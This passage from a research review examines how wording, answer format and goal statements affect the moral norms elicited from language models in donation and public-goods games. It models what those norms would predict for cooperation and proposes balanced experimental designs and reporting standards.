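The answers "good" and "bad" in Pires and colleagues' study are harder to balance. They aren't exact opposites, since a person can be neither, and the study's question, which asks for the model's opinion of the donor, can't be answered yes or no. A researcher could list "bad" first in half of the prompts, or label the two verdicts A and B and swap the labels. This would remove the effect of a preference for a position or a letter. To separate a preference for the word "good" from a lenient view of people, the prompts would also have to ask "Is the donor good?" and "Is the donor bad?"

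A general tendency to answer "good" could explain part of the leniency of newer models. From GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, the log-odds of approval rose by 2.0 for refusing a good recipient and by 1.6 for refusing a bad one. Such a tendency would raise both by similar amounts and move the norm from image scoring to simple standing, without the recipient's reputation mattering any more than before. Real leniency would produce the same results.

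Such a study can balance the answers without becoming larger. Pires and colleagues already had 10,800 versions of the story for each entry. They could have divided these equally among eight forms of the question, with 1,350 stories in each, and measured both the norm and the effect of the question's form on the answers.

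## What an extracted norm predicts

Pires and colleagues built a population model that can predict, for example, whether people in a village would help each other more or less than they do now if everyone judged their neighbours by GPT-4o's norm table. The model also gives an idea of how much a wording error would matter if someone took the measured norm at face value.

### A population that judges by one norm

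The model has 100 people who repeatedly play the donation game in random pairs. Each person follows one of three strategies: always cooperate, always defect, or discriminate (help only recipients with a good reputation). Onlookers then give the donor a new reputation, using the four probabilities in the norm table. Donors who mean to help fail 1% of the time, and onlookers record the wrong reputation equally often.

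Once reputations have settled, each strategy has an average payoff of *F* = *bR* − *cD*, where *R* is the chance of receiving help and *D* the chance of giving it. People tend to copy strategies that earn more. Someone who earns *F* copies someone who earns *F*′ with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(*F*′ − *F*))

An advantage of 2 therefore leads to imitation 88 per cent of the time. People occasionally switch strategy at random, so the population never settles on one mix of strategies. Pires and colleagues calculate how much time it spends in each of the 5,151 possible mixes and average the rate of helping across them, weighted by that time. This average is the cooperation index, *I*, the probability that a donor helps.

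The table gives the index when the benefit of helping is five times what the helper gives up and reputations are public, meaning that everyone has the same opinion of each person. The last column gives the solution to the study's equations for a population in which everyone discriminates.

| Norm | Cooperation index | Share with a good reputation if everyone discriminates |
|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | 0.96 | 98% |
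| Simple standing | 0.75 | 98% |
| Image scoring | 0.51 | 34% |
| Shunning | 0.24 | 34% |

Under image scoring and shunning, discriminators lose their good reputation whenever they refuse to help a bad recipient, so a few mistakes eventually leave most people with a bad reputation. Image scoring does better than shunning, probably because it lets people who help everyone keep a good reputation.

Simple standing has a different weakness. People who help everyone do almost as well as discriminators and can gradually replace them. Once few people discriminate, defecting becomes advantageous. Under stern judging, helping a bad recipient damages the donor's reputation, which puts unconditional helpers at a disadvantage.

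The norms of most of the 21 language models fall between image scoring and simple standing, with an index between 0.5 and 0.75. Only Llama 3.3 70B's norm comes close to the maximum. But these values assume that refusing a good recipient is always bad, and some models' norms allow it.

To see why that matters, suppose that nearly everyone has a good reputation and a share *x* of people discriminate. Someone who stops helping saves *c* but loses help worth *xb*[d(GC) − d(GD)] on average. Helping is therefore worthwhile only if

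*x* > (*c*/*b*) / [d(GC) − d(GD)]

With *b* = 5*c*, the threshold is 20 per cent for the four named norms and 25 per cent for GPT-4o's. For Llama 2 7B's it is 132 per cent, so no number of discriminators could make helping worthwhile, and Pires and colleagues find no cooperation under that norm. They also find clearly different levels of cooperation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemma 2 9B. The two models judge the treatment of bad recipients similarly, but Claude approves of refusing a good recipient in 14.5 per cent of versions and Gemma in 3.3 per cent.

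### When onlookers disagree

With private reputations, people form their own opinions and can disagree. Suppose two of Marta's neighbours disagree about Jonas. Under stern judging, this leads them to disagree about Marta too, whether she helps him or not. Under simple standing, this happens only if she refuses. Under image scoring it never happens, because only her action counts.

The next table shows how many onlookers would think well of a discriminator and of someone who never helps, in a population where nearly everyone discriminates. The figures again come from solving the study's equations.

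| Norm | Public: discriminator / defector | Private: discriminator / defector |
|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | 98% / 3% | 50% / 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% / 5% | 53% / 40% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 88% / 3% | 64% / 6% |
| Image scoring | 34% / 1% | 34% / 1% |

When reputations are private, stern judging makes them worthless, because people who never help are as well regarded as everyone else. Under Llama's norm, discriminators keep a reputation lead of 13 percentage points over people who never help. They gain about 0.67*c* from the extra help this brings and lose about 0.53*c* by helping others, so their net gain is small. In the full model, when reputations are public, Llama's norm produces the most cooperation of the four norms that Pires and colleagues compare in their main text, but it produces almost none when reputations are private. Haiku's norm sustains only moderate cooperation when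 reputations are public, but loses much less of it when they are private.

Real communities fall in between. Pires and colleagues represent gossip as rounds in which one person adopts another's opinions. After as many rounds as there are people, 37 per cent of the original disagreements remain. Newer models have shifted towards simple standing, which could therefore help a community that gossips a lot and harm one that doesn't.

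### What a shift in wording costs

Telling Gemini 1.5 Pro that the goal is to maximise cooperation made its norm more like image scoring. Pires and colleagues did not run their population model on the norms they measured with added instructions, but the four corner values allow a rough estimate. If *x* is d(BC) and *y* is d(BD), then

*I* ≈ 0.75*xy* + 0.96(1 − *x*)*y* + 0.51*x*(1 − *y*) + 0.24(1 − *x*)(1 − *y*)

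| Instruction added | d(BC) | d(BD) | Estimated index, public reputations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.620 | 0.699 | 0.70 |
| Motivation | 0.869 | 0.443 | 0.61 |
| Signalling | 0.641 | 0.297 | 0.54 |

By this estimate, asking Gemini to maximise cooperation would reduce cooperation. When reputations are private, the same instruction would probably increase it, because Gemini's default norm then supports almost no cooperation and only norms close to image scoring support much. A researcher who used one of these prompts to measure Gemini's "natural" norm could therefore predict too much cooperation or too little.

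The estimate assumes that cooperation changes evenly between the corners, which it probably doesn't. If everyone discriminates and reputations are public, raising d(BD) from 0 to 0.05 under image scoring increases the share of people with a good reputation from 34 to 75 per cent. Raising it from 0.50 to 0.55 adds less than one percentage point. A small error caused by wording may therefore matter most for models such as Phi-3.5 Mini, which label almost every refusal to cooperate as bad.

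### Why one bad co-player must stop cooperation

In groups of three where the pot doubles, free riding stops paying if good players contribute less than three-quarters of the time when exactly one co-player is bad. More generally, if *q* is the probability that they contribute in this situation and the pot grows by a factor *R*, free riding doesn't pay if

*R* > 3 / (3 − 2*q*)

If good players always contribute (*q* = 1), *R* would have to exceed 3, which the rules of the game exclude. If they never contribute (*q* = 0), any *R* above 1 is enough. At *R* = 1.1, *q* has to be below 14 per cent. Waiting until both co-players are bad wouldn't work, because free riders rarely end up in the same group while they are still uncommon.

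The rule fixes five entries, which give free riders a bad reputation and let good players withhold cooperation from them without losing their own good reputation. The other seven entries can vary across the 128 norms that Wei and colleagues found, because they concern either situations that are rare in a cooperative population or an action that good players following the rule don't take.

The rule "all good, help; one bad, halt" is what makes cooperation both high and stable when contributing brings little return. In their abstract, Wei and colleagues call the rule necessary for cooperation, but their own search shows that this is too strong. They found 656 stable combinations of a norm and a cooperative strategy at *R* = 2, 250 at *R* = 1.5 and 128 at *R* = 1.1.

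GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro usually disapproved of withholding from a mixed group. If their verdicts determined reputations, a good player who met a free rider could contribute and reward the free rider, or withhold and usually lose their good reputation, which would give others a reason to withhold from them.

This makes the population more vulnerable, but doesn't prove that cooperation would collapse. Wei and colleagues inferred the risk from their theory and did not simulate a population using the models' verdicts. They also cite Suzuki and Akiyama, who found that cooperation in groups of three survived under image scoring as long as players contributed only when both co-players were good.

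The way a question asks for an answer could also do damage. If it made a model answer "unacceptable" more often at random, the effect would be the same as onlookers mistakenly giving people bad reputations. Under the 128 norms, each additional percentage point of such mistakes lowers the payoff by about 2% of the maximum. Twelve of these norms also have a tipping point below which almost everyone ends up with a bad reputation and cooperation stops. In the case Wei and colleagues examined most closely, this became possible only when mistaken bad reputations were more than about 20 times as common as mistaken good ones.

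### What these predictions assume

Pires and colleagues assume that everyone consults the same language model about every encounter and fully adopts its verdict. They acknowledge that researchers have hardly studied whether people take such advice when judging who should help whom. If only a fifth of onlookers adopted the verdicts, an error of 0.25 in one entry would change that entry in the community's average norm by 0.05.

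A community might also use several models. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually give opposite verdicts on Marta, so neighbours who consulted different models would often disagree about her, even if they had seen the same events or read the same public records of who helped whom.

When reputations are private, the population model also treats a fractional entry as a separate random draw for each onlooker. But the language models ran at temperature zero, so two people who described Marta's refusal in the same words would probably get the same verdict. If they described it differently, the difference in wording could lead them to disagree, which would make private reputations less reliable.

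Another simplification is to treat reputations as only good or bad. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested this with language-model agents that played a donation game and sent public messages about donors. When they replaced each message with a 1 or a 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had been told what the digits meant. Even with that explanation, several models cooperated less than with full messages, so a binary reputation may leave out information that agents use.

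### Whether models act on the norms they endorse

These predictions are about people who follow a model's verdicts. When models themselves decide whether to help, the relevant measure is their conduct, which varies far more than their verdicts on helping good recipients. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models played ten kinds of cooperation game with actions labelled by neutral letters. Average cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

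That comparison is somewhat unfair, because Opus played only against fixed strategies, while Nano also played against other language models. But in the first round, before their opponents had done anything, Opus cooperated in every game and Nano in only 2.4 per cent of games.

Several of these models also have a norm table. The first two columns below come from Pires and colleagues, and the last two from Affonso.

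| Model | Approves of helping a good recipient | Approves of refusing a bad one | Cooperates after partner cooperated | Cooperates after partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 83% | 14% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 73% | 13% | 6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 30% | 55% | 9% |

The evidence that Llama and DeepSeek V3 break their own norms is weak, because a partner who has just defected against you is not the same as a stranger with a bad reputation. Llama approves of helping good people and refusing bad ones, yet it cooperated slightly more with partners who had just defected. DeepSeek V3 rarely approves of refusing a bad recipient but nearly always refused to cooperate after a defection.

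*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to indirect reciprocity. Five small open models made single decisions about strangers with a public score from −5 to 5. Cooperation was 53 percentage points higher with high-scoring than with low-scoring strangers in the three reasoning models, and 37 points higher in the other two. A model that always cooperated with high-scoring strangers and never with low-scoring ones would show a difference of 100 points. Telling the models that future opponents would see their choice raised cooperation by 12 points in the reasoning models and 4 in the others. Pires and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B, one of the five models, but Jung and colleagues report these results only by group.

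In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the same model judged donors and decided whether to help. No pair met twice, and after each encounter the recipient described the donor's behaviour to everyone, using one of five tones. The agents mostly praised donors who helped. Reasoning models mostly criticised donors who refused, while other models tended to comment neutrally.

Six of the eight models never helped anyone without these messages. With them, the rate of helping ranged from 60 to 100 per cent, and o4-mini's rose from 0 to 98 per cent. It seems unlikely that o4-mini's standard of good conduct changed that much. The instructions told agents to pursue their own long-term payoff, and the messages made helping profitable.

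The messages are also an imperfect measure of the models' norms, because the recipient had a stake in the outcome and could use criticism to influence what others did. Zhu and colleagues report the tones by whether the donor helped, not by the recipient's reputation, so the results can't distinguish image scoring from simple standing.

A model's actions can also differ from its verdicts when helping others leaves less for itself. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026), agents divided ten points between a member of their own group and an outsider. When GPT-4.1 mini knew only the group labels, it favoured its own group by 6.2 points more than it did without labels. The effect fell to 1.8 points when it could keep points for itself.

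What the agents said also differed from what they did when another group mistreated their own. Some models never said they would leave their group, but paid to leave in at least 30 per cent of cases when Chen offered them the chance. The agents' behaviour also depended on what they had seen others do. GPT-6 Astra nearly always split the points equally after playing with other agents, but favoured its own group by 5.6 points after reading a scripted history in which both groups favoured their own.

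None of these studies measures both a full norm table and the matching conduct in the same model. Pires and colleagues' prompts could be adapted to do this by making the model the donor in half of them and asking whether it would help. If Llama 3.3 70B acted on its norm, it would help good recipients often and bad ones rarely. The theory's prediction is more exact for groups of three, because each of the 128 norms is stable with only one cooperative strategy.

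## Telling a norm apart from an effect of wording

To define semantic bias exactly, take one entry of a norm table and let *F* stand for the facts in the prompt: what the player did, what everyone paid and received, and who had which reputation. Let *d*(*F*, *w*) be the share of approving verdicts when the prompt describes those facts in the words *w*. The semantic bias in that entry is

average of *d*(*F*, *w*) over loaded words − average of *d*(*F*, *w*) over neutral words

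with the same *F* on both sides. A preference for the letter X over Y doesn't count, because neither letter has a relevant connotation. A goal statement doesn't count either, because it changes the task and not the description. "Bias" here means a systematic shift in a measurement, which leaves open whether a model that shifts is making a mistake.

Wording can have a large effect when models play games themselves. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had copies of the same model play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and changed the prompt step by step. Llama 3 70B and two Qwen 2.5 models still cooperated in at least 89 per cent of rounds after the researchers removed the game's name and rescaled the payoffs. When the researchers renamed "Cooperate" and "Defect" to "Circle" and "Square", cooperation fell to between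 36 and 52 per cent. The models were choosing moves rather than judging other players, so the new labels may have changed only what each player expected the other to do.

### Whether "defect" tells the reader anything

One view is that a judge should respond to the word "defect", because it usually implies an obligation. A prompt can state every payoff without saying whether the players had agreed to contribute, and a reader who sees "defect" may reasonably conclude that they had.

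Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, call two descriptions information-equivalent if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker uses. They argue that responding differently to two logically equivalent descriptions is irrational only if the descriptions are also information-equivalent. For example, calling beef "75% lean" instead of "25% fat" may suggest that most beef is fattier.

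Evidence suggests that people who respond to wording are often drawing such inferences. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, gave 597 Americans a report that girls and boys do equally well at maths. Half read that girls do as well as boys, which makes boys the standard of comparison, and half read the reverse. Participants then said which gender they thought was naturally more skilled. Among those who didn't say these sentences had influenced their answer, 77 per cent chose boys after the first version and 35 per cent after the second.

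In a separate task about two invented groups, participants had to infer what a journalist believed from the phrasing of such a comparison. Those whose maths answer had followed the wording gave the expected answer 80 per cent of the time, and the others 70 per cent. The difference is modest, but skill at this task predicted the wording effect better than measures of reflective thinking or of reading other people's emotions. A second experiment found the same relationship with groups that are not stereotyped as good or bad at maths.

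These results explain the effect but don't fully justify it, because inferring what a speaker believes is different from having a good reason to believe it. The report said the two groups performed equally well, so the better interpreters were more likely to reach a conclusion it didn't support.

The opposing view is that the prompt already establishes the facts. Wei and colleagues wrote "Defect" and then described exactly what the player did. A careful reader would rely on that description and ignore the word's other associations, as with a defined term in a contract. "Defect" is also standard jargon in game theory, where it does not imply a promise. A model that recognises the game should interpret the word this way, so the word would add no information about the player.

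The disagreement is largely about who the reader should imagine is speaking. A neighbour who says "he defected" is making an accusation, while a game theorist who writes "D" is filling in a table. The prompts don't indicate which speaker the model should assume, so a shift in its verdict isn't clearly an error. The shift is still a problem for measurement, because if the model condemns a player for breaking an agreement, it is judging a case that none of the twelve entries describes.

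### Tests that could separate the two readings

Suppose a reader gives a probability *q* to the players having agreed to contribute. If the reader approves of withholding at a rate *a*₀ without an agreement and *a*₁ with one, then

approval = (1 − *q*)*a*₀ + *qa*₁

With invented values of *a*₀ = 0.70 and *a*₁ = 0.20, a word that raises *q* from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers approval from 0.65 to 0.45. If the prompt states that nobody had agreed to anything, *q* is 0 and approval should be 0.70 whichever word the prompt uses. If approval were still 0.12 lower with "defect", an inferred agreement couldn't explain the difference.

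Other tests change what the choice of word can reveal:

| Change to the prompt | If the model infers a missing fact | If the word itself moves the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| State whether the players had agreed to contribute | The effect of the name disappears | The effect remains |
| Say that a coin toss decided which names to use | The effect disappears | The effect remains |
| Attribute the word to a neighbour or to a game theorist | The effect is larger with the neighbour | The effect is similar with both |
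| Ask separately what the word implies about the players | Models that infer an agreement shift more | The two answers are unrelated |

No single row is decisive, because a model may fail to use a fact in the prompt. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that extra facts often leave a wording effect in place. Six models chose between a safe option and a gamble, with the safe option described as lives saved or lives lost. Before choosing, each model could open either no information cards or up to two, three or four of seven. With cards available, the gap in choices between the two descriptions shrank in most models, but it was reliably within 10 percentage points in only 2 of 18 combinations of model and card limit. The wording still swayed the model in 10 combinations, and the other 6 were inconclusive.

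Most of the added details counted against the gamble, so part of the shrinkage may come from models avoiding it under either description. The cards also weren't written to clarify what "saved" and "lost" might imply. A sentence about prior agreements would test "defect" more directly. The study covered only models that answer without reasoning first, and it cites other work in which this kind of wording had little effect on reasoning models.

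Spelling out a fact can also have an effect. In *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, Kohankhaki, Tian and colleagues (2024) found that language models trained to classify sentiment more often mislabeled sentences as negative when the sentences explicitly called someone white or Caucasian. They suspect the odd phrasing is the cause, since English texts rarely mention that a person is white, but they didn't test this directly. Similarly, including "Nobody had agreed to contribute" in a prompt might sound like an excuse. A comparison prompt could add an irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as one about where the players sat.

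### Moral content, judgement and the word "morally"

Researchers can also look inside a model to see which parts respond to a word and which respond to the conduct being judged. In November 2026, Liga and colleagues examined 14 open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters to see whether the components behind a moral verdict respond to moral content, to judgements by any standard, or to the word "morally".

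The researchers wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one to three tokens. In 80 pairs the difference is moral, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. In 107 the difference concerns another standard, such as greeting or avoiding the host of a party. The other 40 pairs describe things, such as a harvest after steady rain or severe drought. Five people who didn't know the intended categories checked the pairs. The researchers put each phrase before "is morally" and before "is", then compared the probabilities of 14 approving and 14 disapproving words as the next word.

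They then intervened on attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They ran a model on the worse phrase, replaced one head's output with its output from the better phrase, and measured how much the verdict changed. Ten influential heads in each model had already been identified using an earlier set of moral pairs. On the new pairs, these heads accounted for the same share of the total effect for moral standards as for other standards when the prompt contained "morally" (a ratio of 1.00), and nearly the same share when it didn't (0.90).

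Replacing the ten heads' output with its average reduced the models' preference for the better phrase by 23 per cent in moral pairs and 28 per cent in pairs about other standards. Without the word "morally", the reductions were 18 and 21 per cent. The heads therefore seem to be part of a general mechanism for evaluation that doesn't depend on that word.

Liga and colleagues got a different result using sparse autoencoders, which approximate a model's internal activity as a combination of learned features. They looked for features that were more active on moral prompts, but most of the features they found responded to the word "morally". When non-moral phrases, such as ones about harvests, ended with "is morally", they activated these features 70 to 99 per cent as strongly as moral phrases did. Without the word, the features' activity on moral phrases fell to between 1 and 33 per cent of its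 level with the word. A researcher who had tested only prompts containing "morally" could have mistaken these features for detectors of moral content.

Adding "morally" changed the models' verdicts too. It raised the typical gap between the better and worse phrase from 0.71 to 1.00 for moral pairs, left it almost unchanged for other standards, and lowered it from 0.64 to 0.37 for things. Part of this reflects how readily each sentence leads to an evaluative word, but much of it is sensible. A drought is bad but not morally bad, so the verdict on it should change when "morally" is added.

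The study provides little evidence about action labels. "Morally" is part of the question and appears after both phrases of a pair, so it can't favour either one, whereas "defect" labels only one of the two actions. The phrases also differ in loaded words such as "mocking", which expresses disapproval as well as describing an act, and the attention heads attend more to those words. Repeating the experiment with phrases that differ only in whether an action is called "Y" or "defect" could show whether a label affects the verdict through the same heads. It couldn't show whether the label's influence is a mistake, because a sound inference and a crude association could both work through those heads. The models were also much smaller than GPT-5 probably is, and they completed raw text instead of answering a user.

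### Building a better experiment

A behavioural experiment can address the question about labels directly. A stronger version of Wei and colleagues' comparison would take seven steps.

1. Describe the action by its payoffs alone, and state how each player got their reputation and whether anyone had agreed to contribute.
2. Cross the names with the goal. Half of the prompts use neutral names and half use loaded ones, and within each half, one version states a cooperative goal and the other states none. The goal must not mention punishment or free riding.
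3. Swap the letters, so that X means contributing in half of the neutral prompts and keeping the money in the rest. Affonso draws each game's letters at random from six pairs, such as J and F or Q and X, and also randomises the order of the options in every round.
4. Add invented words, such as "to dax" and "to blick", and swap these too. Letters can have effects of their own, like the preference for A that Sobotka and colleagues found, and so can everyday words. In one of Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's models, internal activity depended on whether "Circle" or "Square" came first. Several loaded words are also necessary, because a result for "defect" might not hold for "withhold" or "shirk".
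5. Replace the good and bad tags with arbitrary ones, such as K and M.
6. Write about twenty paraphrases of the situation, and use every paraphrase in all four combinations of name and goal. The wording of the goal should vary as well.
7. Run each prompt three times to estimate how much the answers vary without any change in wording.

Twelve table entries, four combinations, twenty paraphrases, two tag assignments and three runs give 12 × 4 × 20 × 2 × 3 = 5,760 verdicts per model, about 60 per cent more than Wei and colleagues collected from each of their models. Researchers also need to balance the answer format, which they can do by splitting the paraphrases between two opposite questions.

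### Why arbitrary reputation tags are a fair test

In the theory, "good" and "bad" get their meaning entirely from how people earn each label and how others treat those who have it. Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, call the two labels "arbitrary bookkeeping devices". Unlike actions, which determine payoffs, reputations have no direct consequences.

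Exchanging the two tags everywhere therefore produces an equivalent norm, called the mirror of the original. For a norm that considers the action *a* and the recipient's reputation *r*, the mirrored entry is

*d*′(*r*, *a*) = 1 − *d*(opposite of *r*, *a*)

The recipient's tag changes, and so does the tag that the donor earns. Applied to the four named norms, this gives:

| Norm | Original table | Mirrored table |
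|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) |
| Simple standing | (1, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Shunning | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 1) |
| Stern judging | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |

In the mirrored version of simple standing, where the two tags are swapped, a donor becomes "good" only by refusing a "bad" recipient, and "good" is the tag people want to avoid. The strategy is mirrored too, so people help recipients tagged "bad". Stern judging stays the same when the tags are swapped, so we can't tell from its table alone which tag is the honourable one.

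Peña and colleagues prove that a norm and its mirror, each with its matching strategy, produce the same cooperation and stability. If 98 per cent of people have the good tag in one population, 2 per cent have it in the mirrored one. *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity* (2026) uses the same symmetry to discard duplicates from its 4,096 norm-strategy pairs. Wei and colleagues state the symmetry only for a world without errors, perhaps because their model lets mistaken good tags and mistaken bad tags occur at different rates. The symmetry also holds with errors if those two rates are exchanged along with the tags.

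The tags K and M mean nothing to a language model until the prompt explains them. It is cleaner to explain them by the player's earlier conduct, so that M marks someone who kept their money while both co-players paid, and K marks someone who paid. Explaining M as a player who kept their money last time although both co-players had good standing under the same rules would bring the word "good" back in. Half of the prompts should swap the two explanations. The question should then be which tag the player deserves next, because in the theory the verdict is itself a new reputation.

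If the model judges by the explanations, reversing which letter goes with which explanation will reverse its table of results. Any other result shows that the model is responding to the letters. Replacing the letters with "good" and "bad" while keeping the same explanations then shows how much those words affect its answers beyond the conduct they summarise.

A model can treat "bad" differently from an arbitrary label like M without making a mistake, because "bad" has a meaning in English. But theoretical results about simple standing or stern judging don't depend on that meaning. If a model follows one of these norms with "bad" tags but not with arbitrary tags that the prompt explains, comparing its table with the theory is misleading.

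### A worked example

The approval rates in this example are invented. They are for one entry of the group table, in which a good player keeps their money in a group with one good and one bad co-player. Each rate is an average over twenty paraphrases.

| | Neutral names | Loaded names | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goal | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Cooperative goal | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.40 | |

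The main effect of the names is the difference between the column averages:

0.40 − 0.55 = −0.15

The main effect of the goal is the difference between the row averages:

0.65 − 0.30 = +0.35

The interaction shows whether the goal changes the effect of the names. Loaded names lower approval by 0.20 without the goal and by 0.10 with it, so the interaction is

(0.60 − 0.70) − (0.20 − 0.40) = +0.10

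In this example the goal matters more than the names, and it halves their effect. The model might rely on the connotation of "defect" mainly when it has no other standard for judging the action. The effect of the names still shrinks, from −0.98 to −0.44, when the calculation is repeated in log-odds to guard against an artefact of the probability scale.

The goal raised approval by 0.30 when the names stayed neutral, but the loaded names offset part of that rise. A researcher who compared only the top left cell with the bottom right one would find a rise of 0.20 and might mistake it for the effect of the goal alone.

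### Many wordings or many repeats

The average effect of −0.15 could hide large differences between paraphrases. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a researcher tried only five and found these effects of the loaded names:

−0.45, −0.30, −0.05, 0.00, +0.05

Their average is also −0.15. A researcher who used only the first paraphrase would report a strong semantic bias, while one who used only the last would report a slight effect in the opposite direction. As with Wei and colleagues' fifty repeats, running either prompt a thousand times wouldn't reveal the disagreement.

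The standard deviation of the five effects is 0.215, so the standard error of their average is 0.215/√5, or about 0.10. With so few paraphrases, the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.42 to +0.12, so the researcher can't tell whether the loaded names matter. About twenty paraphrases with the same spread would narrow the interval to 0.10 on either side of the average.

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) reports 3,280 answers to only two prompts, which were logically equivalent versions of a voting problem. Each of 82 models answered each version 20 times. The models chose option B in 4.3 per cent of answers to one version and 68.8 per cent of answers to the other. This gap is far too large to be chance variation in the answers. But with one prompt for each version, the study can't show which difference between the two texts caused the gap, or whether other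 texts with the same emphasis would produce it.

Huang handles this problem better by using twelve matched pairs of questions for each dilemma and calculating margins of error from differences between the dilemmas rather than from the number of answers.

### What to report with an elicited norm

Researchers who can't run all of these checks can still report which ones they left out. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), a study of models that exchange messages before playing games, is a good example. It reports that the actions were always called A and B, that A always came first, and that the payoffs always appeared in the same order. It also reports that the main results were not retested with any of these changed, and calls this "an unresolved robustness question".

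A report of an elicited norm should state:

- the exact model, the dates of the answers, the temperature, and how much the model reasoned;
- the full text of every prompt, including the system prompt;
- which facts the prompt gave about payoffs, earlier conduct and agreements, and which it left open;
- the names of the actions and reputations, and which of them the researchers swapped;
- any goal or standard in the instructions;
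- the form of the answer, the scoring rule, and the share of unusable answers for each table entry;
- the number of paraphrases and the number of repeats, as separate figures;
- each entry's value under neutral and loaded names, with its spread across paraphrases.

The last item matters most for anyone who wants to use the result. The statement "The model follows image scoring" leaves out all of these conditions. In the invented example, a more useful statement would be that the model approved of withholding from a mixed group in 40 per cent of cases with neutral names and no stated goal, and in 20 per cent when the prompt called the action "defect" or a similar word.
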